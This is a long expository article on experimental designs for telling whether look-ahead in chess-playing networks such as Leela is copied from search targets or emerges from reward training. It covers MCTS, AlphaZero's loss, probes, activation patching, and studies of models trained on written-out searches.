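# Experimental designs for separating copied search from emergent planning in neural networks

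## Training a network on search results and training it on reward

For most of the history of computer chess, programs chose their moves by search. They tried sequences of moves, compared the positions at the end and played the first move of the best sequence. Many current programs pair search with a neural network, and the network can play strongly even with the search switched off. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in several such networks. Look-ahead here means computation inside the network that represents specific future actions and uses them to choose the present one. The origin of this look-ahead is unclear. Some of these networks learned by matching the output of a search program, so their look-ahead may come from that search. Others learned only from the reward that their own actions earned, with no search program involved.

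### Policy networks and value networks

A policy network is a neural network that takes a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. A value network takes the same input and outputs an estimate of how well things will end. AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, does both jobs with a single network, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as

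$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

$s$ is the board position and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds the move probabilities, and $v$ estimates the final result $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. For chess, the policy output covers 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

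Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine with the same design. Its policy network is a decent player on its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite a bot that used only the policy network and reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

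### Monte Carlo tree search

An external search is a program outside the network that tries out sequences of actions and compares the results. AlphaZero and Leela both use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of positions connected by moves, starting from the current position. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the search stores the prior $P(s,a)$, or the policy network's probability for the move; the visit count $N(s,a)$; and the mean value $Q(s,a)$ of everything it has evaluated below that move.

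The program then repeats one cycle, a simulation, many times over. It starts with selection. From the root, the program walks down the tree, and at every node it follows the move with the highest score. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give Leela's version of the score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N(s,a)}\,P(s,a)$$

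Here $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves from $s$. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. The number $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The walk eventually reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy output gives the priors for the new position's moves, and the value output estimates who is winning. For checkmates and draws, Leela's search skips the network and scores the position exactly, using the rules of chess.

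In the last step, called backup, the program carries the new value back up the path to the root, averages it into the $Q$ of each move on the path and adds one to each move's $N$. In a two-player game the value changes sign at every step, because the players have opposing goals and alternate moves. The next simulation starts from the root with slightly different scores. The search budget is the number of simulations the program runs for each decision, which was 800 in AlphaZero's training.

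### The AlphaZero training loop

When the budget runs out, the visit counts at the root show where the search spent its effort. The program turns them into a policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the program rescales these numbers to add up to 1. When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, $\pi$ is each move's share of the visits. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most visited move. This $\pi$ is the search target, a training label that external search computes.

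AlphaZero begins with random parameters and plays against itself. It runs a search at every turn, with some random noise on the root priors so that unlikely moves get a try, and draws its move from $\pi$. It stores each position together with its $\pi$, and once the game is over it attaches the result $z$ to all of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

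The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search target and the network's policy, which is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\pi$. The third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then guides the searches in the next games. Silver and colleagues trained for 700,000 steps, using 4,096 positions in each, and the chess version played 44 million games against itself.

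The loop works because the search usually selects better moves than the network that guided it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) attributes this to visits concentrating on the root moves with the highest values, provided the value estimates are accurate enough. Training the network towards $\pi$ therefore moves it towards a stronger policy, which then guides the next search.

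Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations the visit counts are 20, 70 and 10, so with $\tau = 1$ the target is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). (At $\tau = 0.5$ it would be about (0.07, 0.91, 0.02).) The policy part of the loss, in natural logarithms, is

$$-(0.2\ln 0.6 + 0.7\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.18$$

The policy part of the loss cannot fall to zero, because the target is spread over three moves; a perfect match would give about 0.80. Here the policy part is about 1.18. If the value output was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the value part adds $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$, for a total of about 1.99 before the penalty on large parameters.

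The visit counts also contain some information about how good the moves are. According to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the moves' selection scores approach one another during a search. With $c = 1.25$, the bonus after 100 simulations is about 0.36 for A and 0.05 for B. For their scores to be equal, B's mean value must be about 0.3 higher than A's. The search found that difference by examining later positions, and the target passes it to the network in compressed form.

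The information missing from the target matters more for the question of copying. Nearly all of the 70 visits to B continued to positions below it, such as the opponent's replies and the answers to those replies, but the three numbers don't record which positions those were. The label would be 0.7 whether the search followed a single forced reply to a great depth or spread its visits over ten different replies. Silver and colleagues mention an older chess program, Meep, whose training updated every node of its search, whereas AlphaZero trains only on the root. AlphaZero's network does train on some of the replies later, when the game continues and the new position gets its own search and target, but they are separate examples, with nothing to mark them as the reason for the earlier 0.7.

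Leela's targets have the same form. In its self-play, the number of visits per search varies, because the search stops once further visits barely change the distribution at the root. When Sandmann and colleagues reran this procedure on two sets of chess puzzles, the search stopped after a median of 809 visits on one set and 861 on the other.

### Training on reward alone

A reward-trained network learns without search and without expert labels. It acts, collects whatever reward follows and adjusts itself. The standard method is the policy gradient. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, use the form

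$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

At time $t$, the network has received the observations $h_t$ and drawn the action $a_t$ from its own policy $\pi_\theta$. The return $g_t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards usually weighted less. The network's value output $v_\theta(h_t)$ estimates that return. The update makes the action more likely if the return exceeds the estimate and less likely if it falls short. In practice, Guez and colleagues add up real rewards for a limited number of steps and estimate the rest with the value output, so even this training depends partly on the network's own predictions.

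The table shows how much each of the two signals raises or lowers the network's raw scores in the three-move example. The network converts these scores into probabilities. The value estimate is again 0.1, and in both reward rows the network happened to play A.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Search target | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Push from the search target | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
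| Push from reward, after A and a loss | −0.44 | +0.33 | +0.11 |
| Push from reward, after A and a win | +0.36 | −0.27 | −0.09 |

The search target compares all three moves at once and singles out B. Reward training uses only the result of one game. After a loss, it lowers the probability of A and raises those of B and C in proportion to their existing values, because the game doesn't show which of the two is better. If the opponent blunders forty moves later and the network wins, the same update rule strengthens a poor move. Such errors average out over many games, which is one reason reward training tends to need many games.

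The policy target for each position is also available as soon as the search there ends, whereas the value target has to wait for the game's final result (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026). One game therefore yields dozens of policy targets but only one outcome, which all its positions share. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) conjecture that search gives MuZero, an agent that searches with a learned model, a stronger signal than Q-learning does, which learns action values from reward without search.

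The two kinds of training are more similar than the table suggests. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the policy with the highest expected value, minus a penalty for straying from the prior. The approximation becomes exact as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Reward-only methods often optimise a very similar objective. The main difference is where the values come from, since a search computes them by evaluating positions several moves ahead, while a reward-trained agent has to learn them from what happens when it plays on.

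Both losses depend only on the network's outputs, and neither contains a term for look-ahead. Any internal computation that produces the right probabilities is therefore enough. This includes pattern recognition, which means choosing an action from learned features of the present situation without working out what would follow.

### Chess puzzles and Sokoban

To find look-ahead, researchers need situations in which pattern recognition is likely to fail, and chess puzzles are a good source of them. Each puzzle in the Lichess collection starts from a position with a single winning move and comes with a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. In Jenner and colleagues' running example, White moves a knight to a square where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move makes little sense unless the player considers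 the rook move that follows.

Many puzzles are easier than that, so Jenner and colleagues filtered an initial set of 900,000. They removed every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also removed puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because when Leela fails there is no known line of play to look for inside it. This left about 22,500 puzzles. Results on this set apply to hard tactical positions that Leela gets right, and may be weak evidence about its ordinary play.

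Sokoban is a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player can push one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and the level can't be solved unless that corner is a marked square. Guez and colleagues use 10-by-10 levels with four boxes. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step, and the attempt ends after 120 steps. A 40-step solution that never pushes a box off a target scores 10 + 4 − 0.4 = 13.6. Pushing a box into an unmarked corner loses only 0.01 points, the same as any other step, so the agent gets no immediate penalty for the mistake and only misses points it could have earned later.

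A program generates the Sokoban levels, so an agent can train on hundreds of thousands of them and then face new ones, where memorised solutions don't help. For their medium-difficulty set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a smaller trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts. Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles in a similar way. Sokoban has no opponent, however, so a plan does not have to allow for replies.

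### Probes, activation patching and ablation

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read specific information from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To look for future moves in a chess network, they record the activations for thousands of puzzles, label each puzzle with the third move of its principal variation, train the probe on some of the puzzles and test it on the rest. They also train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. If the two probes are equally accurate, the first is computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it.

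Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information held at a particular place in it. Researchers take a position and make a corrupted version, for example by adding a pawn or moving a piece. They run the network on the corrupted version and save its activations. Then they run it on the original position, but overwrite the activations at one place with the saved ones before the computation continues. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the output depended on information held there. The usual measure is the drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$; a drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to about 18%. The result depends heavily on the choice of corruption. Jenner and colleagues generate a few hundred candidates for each position and choose one that ruins Leela's best move while hardly altering the output of the small network, so that the patch mostly affects whatever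 Leela computes beyond simple heuristics.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. Leela's network is a transformer whose attention heads move information between the 64 squares of the board. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and researchers can set a single weight to zero to cut one route between two squares. However, zeros may put the network in a state that never arises in normal play, and its output may then get worse for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. To account for this, Jenner and colleagues compare cutting one weight with cutting the other 4,095 in the same head.

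Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead in the policy network of Leela, a chess engine. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes and interventions to find plans in DRC, a recurrent Sokoban agent trained on reward alone. The Leela network, by contrast, is search-distilled, meaning that its developers trained it to match search results, here taken from an earlier model's games, and it can play without the search. That search considered the opponent's replies, but the policy labels contained only the share of visits each move received at the root. The network also learned from game results to predict the winner, through a value output that shares nearly all of its layers with the policy. Leela's look-ahead may therefore derive from the search, or a network of this kind may develop it under any training that pushes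 it hard enough towards good moves.

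## What "copied" and "emergent" can mean

If a search-distilled network plays strong moves in positions that were not in its training data, at least three explanations are possible. They differ on what is inside the network and what the search targets contributed.

On the *absorbed-answers account*, the network has learned which features of a position go with which search targets. It recognizes these patterns instead of looking ahead as the search did.

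On the *search-dependent account*, the network does look ahead, but it learned to do so only because it was trained on search targets. The same network would have learned something simpler if it had been trained on reward alone.

On the *any-signal account*, the network looks ahead, but it could have learned to do so without the search. Looking ahead is a good way to find good moves, so any training that rewards good moves would eventually have produced it.

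Whether a network would have learned look-ahead from reward training depends on how much data, training time and network capacity the comparison allows. Reward training might produce the same look-ahead as copying, but only after a hundred times as many games. Different accounts can also be true of the same network in different positions, since it might recognise common tactics without looking ahead and search only when the position is unusual.

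Researchers use "emergent" in two senses, so the word alone doesn't separate these accounts. Jenner and colleagues study algorithms that "emerge within the network", meaning that nobody programmed them into it. Leela's look-ahead is emergent in that sense regardless of what the search contributed. Bush and colleagues use the word for planning in an agent that had no search program and no explicit model of its environment. Leela's look-ahead would come close to that stronger sense only if the any-signal account were true.

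"Copied" is ambiguous too, because a network can copy an expert's actions or the method used to choose them. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to output the expert's action. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) proposes procedure cloning, in which the network also learns to predict, step by step, the intermediate computations that led to the action, such as the steps of a breadth-first search or of MCTS. In navigation, manipulation and game tasks, procedure cloning generalised much better to new configurations than improved versions of behavioural cloning did. AlphaZero's policy training is closer to behavioural cloning. Its label covers every legal move instead of just one, but doesn't include the search steps that produced it.

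### Training on written-out searches

Some language models have had the working to learn from. Most of these experiments use A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path to a goal. A* keeps a list of places that it has discovered but not yet examined, and it always examines the place $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the cost of getting from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. In a maze, $h(n)$ is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

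In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) recorded runs of the A\* search algorithm as text. In their 3-by-3 example, the start is at (0,2) and the goal is at (1,0). The entry "create 0 1 c1 c2" records that A\* discovered the square (0,1), which is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. They trained transformers from scratch to read a maze and write out the whole search, including dead ends, followed by the solution. In one version, A\* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had only one correct trace. The models reproduced that trace exactly in more than 90% of the test mazes, although the traces were thousands of tokens long. Judged by its written output alone, this is about as close as a network can get to copying a procedure.

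Lehnert and colleagues then trained a model to depart from A*. They first trained it on Sokoban searches in which A* broke ties at random. They then had it write 32 searches for each training puzzle and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original. They fine-tuned the model on the new collection and repeated the process twice. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, up from 90.8%, and its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. The team says it no longer imitates A*.

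In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 500,000 written-out searches generated by twelve strategies for Countdown, a game of combining four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18 as (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). Only about 57% of the searches found a solution. The model solved 51% of new problems, while a model trained only on correct solutions solved 26%. It did not settle on any one of the twelve strategies. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search, scoring 0.57, where 1 would mean identical sets. Further training for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method. With the reinforcement learning method, its searches also became less like the twelve originals. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve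 strategies had solved.

The most recent of these experiments used language models that already knew English. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) had Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters prove statements from a list of rules and facts. The models first trained on written-out searches from either A\* or Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A\* with $h$ set to zero. The main measure of their search was efficiency, the number of steps in the shortest proof divided by the number of steps the model took. On the problems the models solved, their efficiency was close to the efficiency of the algorithm they had learned from, and Opedal and colleagues conclude that this training is quite effective at imitating the exact search order.

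The measurements support a slightly weaker conclusion, because two searches can take the same number of steps in a different order and get the same efficiency score. The models' scores also cover only the problems they solved, while the algorithms' scores cover the full test set.

Opedal and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with four different rewards. On the dataset with the smaller search space, all four raised accuracy. Rewarding only correct proofs raised it most, while the three rewards that also considered how long the search was or how much work it took led to more efficient proofs. The trade-off was similar on the dataset with the larger search space, except that the 3-billion-parameter model was most accurate before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep a search efficient or make it less so, depending on the reward.

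None of this shows that the written search produces the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on A* traces for 30-by-30 mazes and writing a program that replays each trace and flags any illegal step. They also trained models on the same mazes, each paired with the trace of an unrelated maze. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to both kinds of model. The table gives results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

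| Type of maze and training traces | Solved | Valid traces among solved mazes | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid traces after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

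A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10%. Writing out a search therefore helped a great deal, even when it was a search of the wrong maze. In the random-wall mazes, reinforcement learning made the model trained on correct traces much better at finding paths, while its written searches got worse. The traces were also valid less often on problems harder than those in training. In a separate test on loop-free mazes that needed the longest searches, only about half of the correct solutions came with a valid trace.

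The swapped-trace models must find their paths by some computation other than the search they write down. This doesn't prove the same of models trained on correct traces, whose written searches may help them find the path. But Valmeekam and colleagues found that valid traces and correct solutions didn't always occur together in Lehnert and colleagues' original model either. Even a network trained on the full procedure may mainly learn to reproduce its written form.

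### The confound argument

Leela's training data contained no written-out searches. Lehnert and colleagues point out that AlphaZero and MuZero train their networks on the output of a search and treat the search itself as a black box. The worry about Leela must therefore be less direct, and it takes the form of a short argument:

1. Leela's policy network looks ahead.
2. Its developers trained it on the output of a search.
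3. Therefore its look-ahead does not show that training on reward alone yields planning.

The first premise holds in a limited form. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles with a single best line of play. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcast host Filan that he and his colleagues had hoped to find a clear search tree but had to settle for a broader finding, that the network represents moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its present move. The experiments don't show whether the network starts from a checkmate it could give and prepares for it, or goes through its candidate moves and judges each by what could follow.

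The second premise is true but leaves out the game results, which trained mostly the same layers. Someone could credit the look-ahead to those results instead of the search. Leela trained on both signals together, so we can't tell from it what either would have done alone.

The conclusion follows, because we can't establish from one network with two possible causes that one of them is sufficient. But it does not imply that Leela got its look-ahead from the search. That stronger claim, which is easily confused with the first, needs another premise, that search targets somehow convey look-ahead to the network.

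The natural reply is that visit counts do not contain the search tree, so the network had to find its own way to match them. It can't be running MCTS as the program does, because a search makes hundreds of full network passes, which can't fit within a single pass through Leela's 15 layers. If "copied" means that the network took its procedure from the search, then Leela's look-ahead is not copied.

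The reply does not refute the search-dependent account, because a target can favour look-ahead without describing it. In a sharp tactical position, the right label depends on what happens several moves later, so a network that works out those moves fits the label better than one that relies on simple patterns. Each of these positions therefore pushes the network towards look-ahead. Reward does too, but its signal is much noisier. Search targets also teach the network good moves in the later positions, and it could reuse that knowledge when it looks ahead. Reward teaches this too, though more slowly. It is still unclear whether the clearer signal from search targets only speeds up learning or lets the network learn something it would never learn from reward in practice.

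Bush and colleagues report planning in DRC, which was trained without search targets, so the general claim that reward alone can yield planning doesn't depend on Leela. But DRC plays Sokoban, and its recurrent network can repeat the same computation several times before each move. Its success doesn't show what Leela's very different network would have learned from reward alone.

### Why strong play cannot decide

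Jenner writes that he was convinced before the project began that Leela must do something search-like, because it played so well. Strong play is a reasonable ground for suspecting search, but we can't tell from it what training produced that strength.

Take a position $s$ with exactly one winning move, $a^*$. With a large enough budget, the search finds that the other moves don't win and gives nearly all its visits to $a^*$. A reward-trained network that learns its task completely also ends up choosing $a^*$, because no other move earns the win. Write $\pi_n$ for the search target after $n$ simulations and $\pi_{\theta_t}$ for the policy after an amount $t$ of successful reward training. Then

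$$\pi_n(a^* \mid s) \to 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_{\theta_t}(a^* \mid s) \to 1$$

as $n$ and $t$ grow. A network that matches the search perfectly and a network that has mastered the game through reward will play the same move. So would a gigantic table listing the best move for every position, which contains no look-ahead at all.

Real networks fall short of this limit, and their mistakes may be more informative than their successes. A search with a small budget misses certain kinds of tactics, and a network trained on its output may miss the same ones. Positions with several winning moves could also be informative. AlphaZero's value target is +1 whether a win takes three moves or thirty, so both count as optimal play, and networks trained in different ways may choose differently between them.

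Behaviour is also weak evidence of how a network works internally. Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero runs an explicit search. Complex learned heuristics might produce the same results, so the researchers examined DRC's internal activations rather than taking its performance as proof of planning.

### Two definitions of planning

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should generalise fairly easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it gets more time to think. Many older definitions instead require an agent to deliberate with an explicit model of its environment. Guez and colleagues question this requirement by imagining a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly, and asking whether a definition should exclude it.

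The imagined emulator is in effect an ideal search-distilled network. This definition counts it as a planner if it behaves like one, whether it works by look-ahead or by storing an immense number of patterns. That suits Guez and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether a general-purpose network could do a planner's job, but it is less suited to separating the three accounts.

Two parts of the test also fit Leela badly. Its policy network makes one pass of fixed length, so it can't use extra thinking time unless someone alters it. Learning from little data is a property of the training, not the finished network, so two identical networks could get different verdicts if one had needed more data to reach the same parameters.

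Bush and colleagues define planning by what happens inside the agent. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. It doesn't need an explicit model of the world, as long as it predicts consequences by some means. The emulator therefore counts as a planner only if its internal computation has these features, which rules out a table of best moves, however well it plays.

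Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires more than look-ahead, but not necessarily internal search. Jenner describes a network that evaluates one promising line, rates it as bad and falls back on a move that seems safe. This network forms a plan, evaluates it and acts on the result without comparing two lines. Bush and colleagues say the Leela study found evidence of look-ahead but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. The case that Leela plans is weakest on evaluation, because a network can represent a future move without predicting whether it turns out well.

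Neither definition depends on whether the training used a search, so a network could count as a planner under both even if it learned to plan from targets produced by a search.

### Where pattern recognition ends

When Jenner presented the Leela results on the forum LessWrong, the commenter p.b. questioned whether they showed look-ahead, suggesting that Leela may instead recognise patterns several moves long.

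The example was the knight sacrifice from the Leela study, where the knight lands on g6 and the rook gives checkmate on h4. A network might first learn that this knight move is often good when the black king is in the corner on h8, a white piece covers the escape square g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The sacrifice sometimes fails, so the network learns exceptions. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. With enough exceptions, the network gets these positions right without playing through the moves.

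Such a network would still need information about h4. If researchers disrupted that information, the network would be less likely to choose the knight move, just as a network that looked ahead would be. p.b. therefore argued that the study's methods could not, even in principle, distinguish the two kinds of network.

Jenner answered that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the knight trick for those exact squares, or in a form that also covers the mirror image with the king on a8. It could also learn that the pawn in front of the king is effectively pinned and so doesn't really protect g6, which would also help it judge captures by other pieces. At the far end is a player that relies on simple, general tree search and whose success depends only on a problem's depth and branching. Humans don't play like that, and Jenner placed Leela somewhere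 in the middle. He pointed to parts of the network, mainly certain attention heads, that seem to handle future moves across a wide range of positions.

Finding general parts in Leela did not satisfy p.b., who accepted that it has circuits for working out whether a piece can reach a square. If no training game had ever shown a piece blocking this kind of checkmate, a pattern recogniser would not know that the bishop's route to h6 mattered. A player that looks ahead would reach the position after the rook move, see the block and reject the idea. There are also so many possible deep combinations that almost every one is new, so calculation can find them but pattern recognition cannot. In a fast game, p.b. would find the knight move instantly, whereas calculating takes deliberate effort.

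Jenner also saw generalisation as a matter of degree. A network that had seen one blocked checkmate on h4 might apply what it learned only there, along the whole h-file, to any rook checkmate, or even to a rook trapping a queen. p.b. replied that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some networks that are clearly on the pattern side would still produce the same measurements.

Part of this dispute is over what "looking ahead" means. For Jenner, a network looks ahead if it represents particular future moves and uses them to decide. p.b. also requires the network to go through the resulting positions and assess them, which is closer to what Bush and colleagues mean by planning.

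The remaining question is empirical and concerns unfamiliar positions. p.b. is right that damage to a future square doesn't by itself show what kind of computation used it. Jenner's best evidence is that the same components serve many different tactics, which would be unexpected if the network had learned a collection of separate rules. But those components might only work out which squares a piece can reach, and p.b. allows for that. To test between the two views, p.b. suggested withholding one tactical pattern from part of the training. Jenner replied that the outcome would depend on how broad the pattern was. Very deep combinations are a poor test because a 15-layer network might look two or three moves ahead and then run out of layers.

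If p.b. is right about Leela, the first premise of the confound argument is false in the sense p.b. cares about, and Leela has no look-ahead whose origin needs explaining. The same doubt applies to reward-trained networks, which could accumulate rules and exceptions from millions of games without learning from a search.

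## Look-ahead in chess networks trained on search results

Most of the internal evidence on search-distilled chess networks comes from T82, one version of Leela. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it was the strongest officially supported Leela network when Jenner and colleagues began their study.

T82's developers trained it by supervised learning on searches that an earlier Leela model had guided, whereas AlphaZero's network guided the searches it learned from. Jenner and colleagues consider the two objectives similar, since both train the network to match the output of a full search. T82 is a clearer case of copying in one respect, because any look-ahead it developed could not feed back into the searches and improve its labels. But if the earlier model already looked ahead, its look-ahead also shaped those labels, which makes the case less clear.

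The original T82 takes the last eight positions of a game as input. Patching requires altered positions, and it is hard to make up a plausible history for them, so Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to play from the current position alone. The fine-tuned version was as strong as the original.

### Traces of the third move

In these studies, a "move" is one player's turn. The solver makes the first and third moves of a puzzle, and the opponent makes the second. In the earlier example, the first move is the knight sacrifice on g6 and the third is the rook's checkmate on h4.

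Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles using a weak network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if this network failed to find the solver's moves but gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%. The second condition selected puzzles in which the reply is close to forced, since otherwise nobody could predict the third move from the starting position. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

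Jenner and colleagues then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, the largest effect came from the square where they had altered the board, which is the only place where the two inputs differ. In the last layers, it came from the first move's target square, which the network uses to compute that move's score. In the layers between, the third move's target square had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%.

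Jenner and colleagues found no comparable trace of the opponent's reply, even in puzzles where it lands on a different square from the other moves, so their evidence covers only part of the line. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best answer does not make the first move look worse.

If the network uses the rook move to choose the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6. Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) appears to carry it. Patching this head had a much larger average effect than patching any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that brings information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and generally lowered them far more than zeroing the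 other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles, though, the drop was smaller than 1.5, so this cannot be the only route.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Each attends along the lines of movement of one type of piece. By inspecting random positions, the researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. When the third move was a rook move, they cut the flow of information out of its target square in the rook heads, leaving only the link back to the rook's starting square. In 60% of the puzzles with a solution longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect.

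The last piece of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. It starts from the first move's target square $t_1$ and estimates the third move's target square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the network's activation vector at square $y$, the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$, and the softmax turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe predicted the correct square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters.

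That comparison doesn't show how easily one could guess the third move from the board and the first move alone. The filter is some evidence that the third move is hard to guess, because the weak network gave it a probability below 10%. Still, the interventions are better evidence than the probe, because they show that Leela's choice depends on what is stored at the future square.

All these effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares. In that group, zeroing the one special weight in L12H12 did less damage than zeroing the rest of the head. The best-understood part of Leela's look-ahead may therefore be specific to sacrifices, or at least to captures on the square where a piece has just landed.

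### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed up on this difference by sorting puzzles by where the moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, while in a "123" puzzle all three land on different squares. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, and no single head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles.

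The same labels work for longer solutions, and Cruz used them to look for the fifth and seventh moves, with a separate set of 2,200 seven-move puzzles. The count starts with the move Leela has to choose now, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth, six turns later. The probe was less accurate for moves further ahead. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still above that of a probe on a random network. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of what Leela can represent.

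How the effects repeat along a line is more informative than the maximum depth. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the third and fourth moves share a square, and hardly any in 11233 puzzles, where the opponent's fourth move lands on the same square as the fifth. The third move shows the same contrast. Cruz concludes that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves by similar means, and head L12H12 appears to bring information back from both the third and fifth moves. Separately learned tricks would have no obvious reason to share parts. But the parts are not fully general. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, matters more in those that do not. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

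Cruz also looked for internal search, using 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore represents moves from both lines at once, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. It is less clear whether the network compares the lines. When two moves hold nearly all the probability, anything that lowers one move's probability must raise the other's. Each line's third-move square could support only that line's first move, and the network could compare the two moves only at the output, where it converts scores into probabilities.

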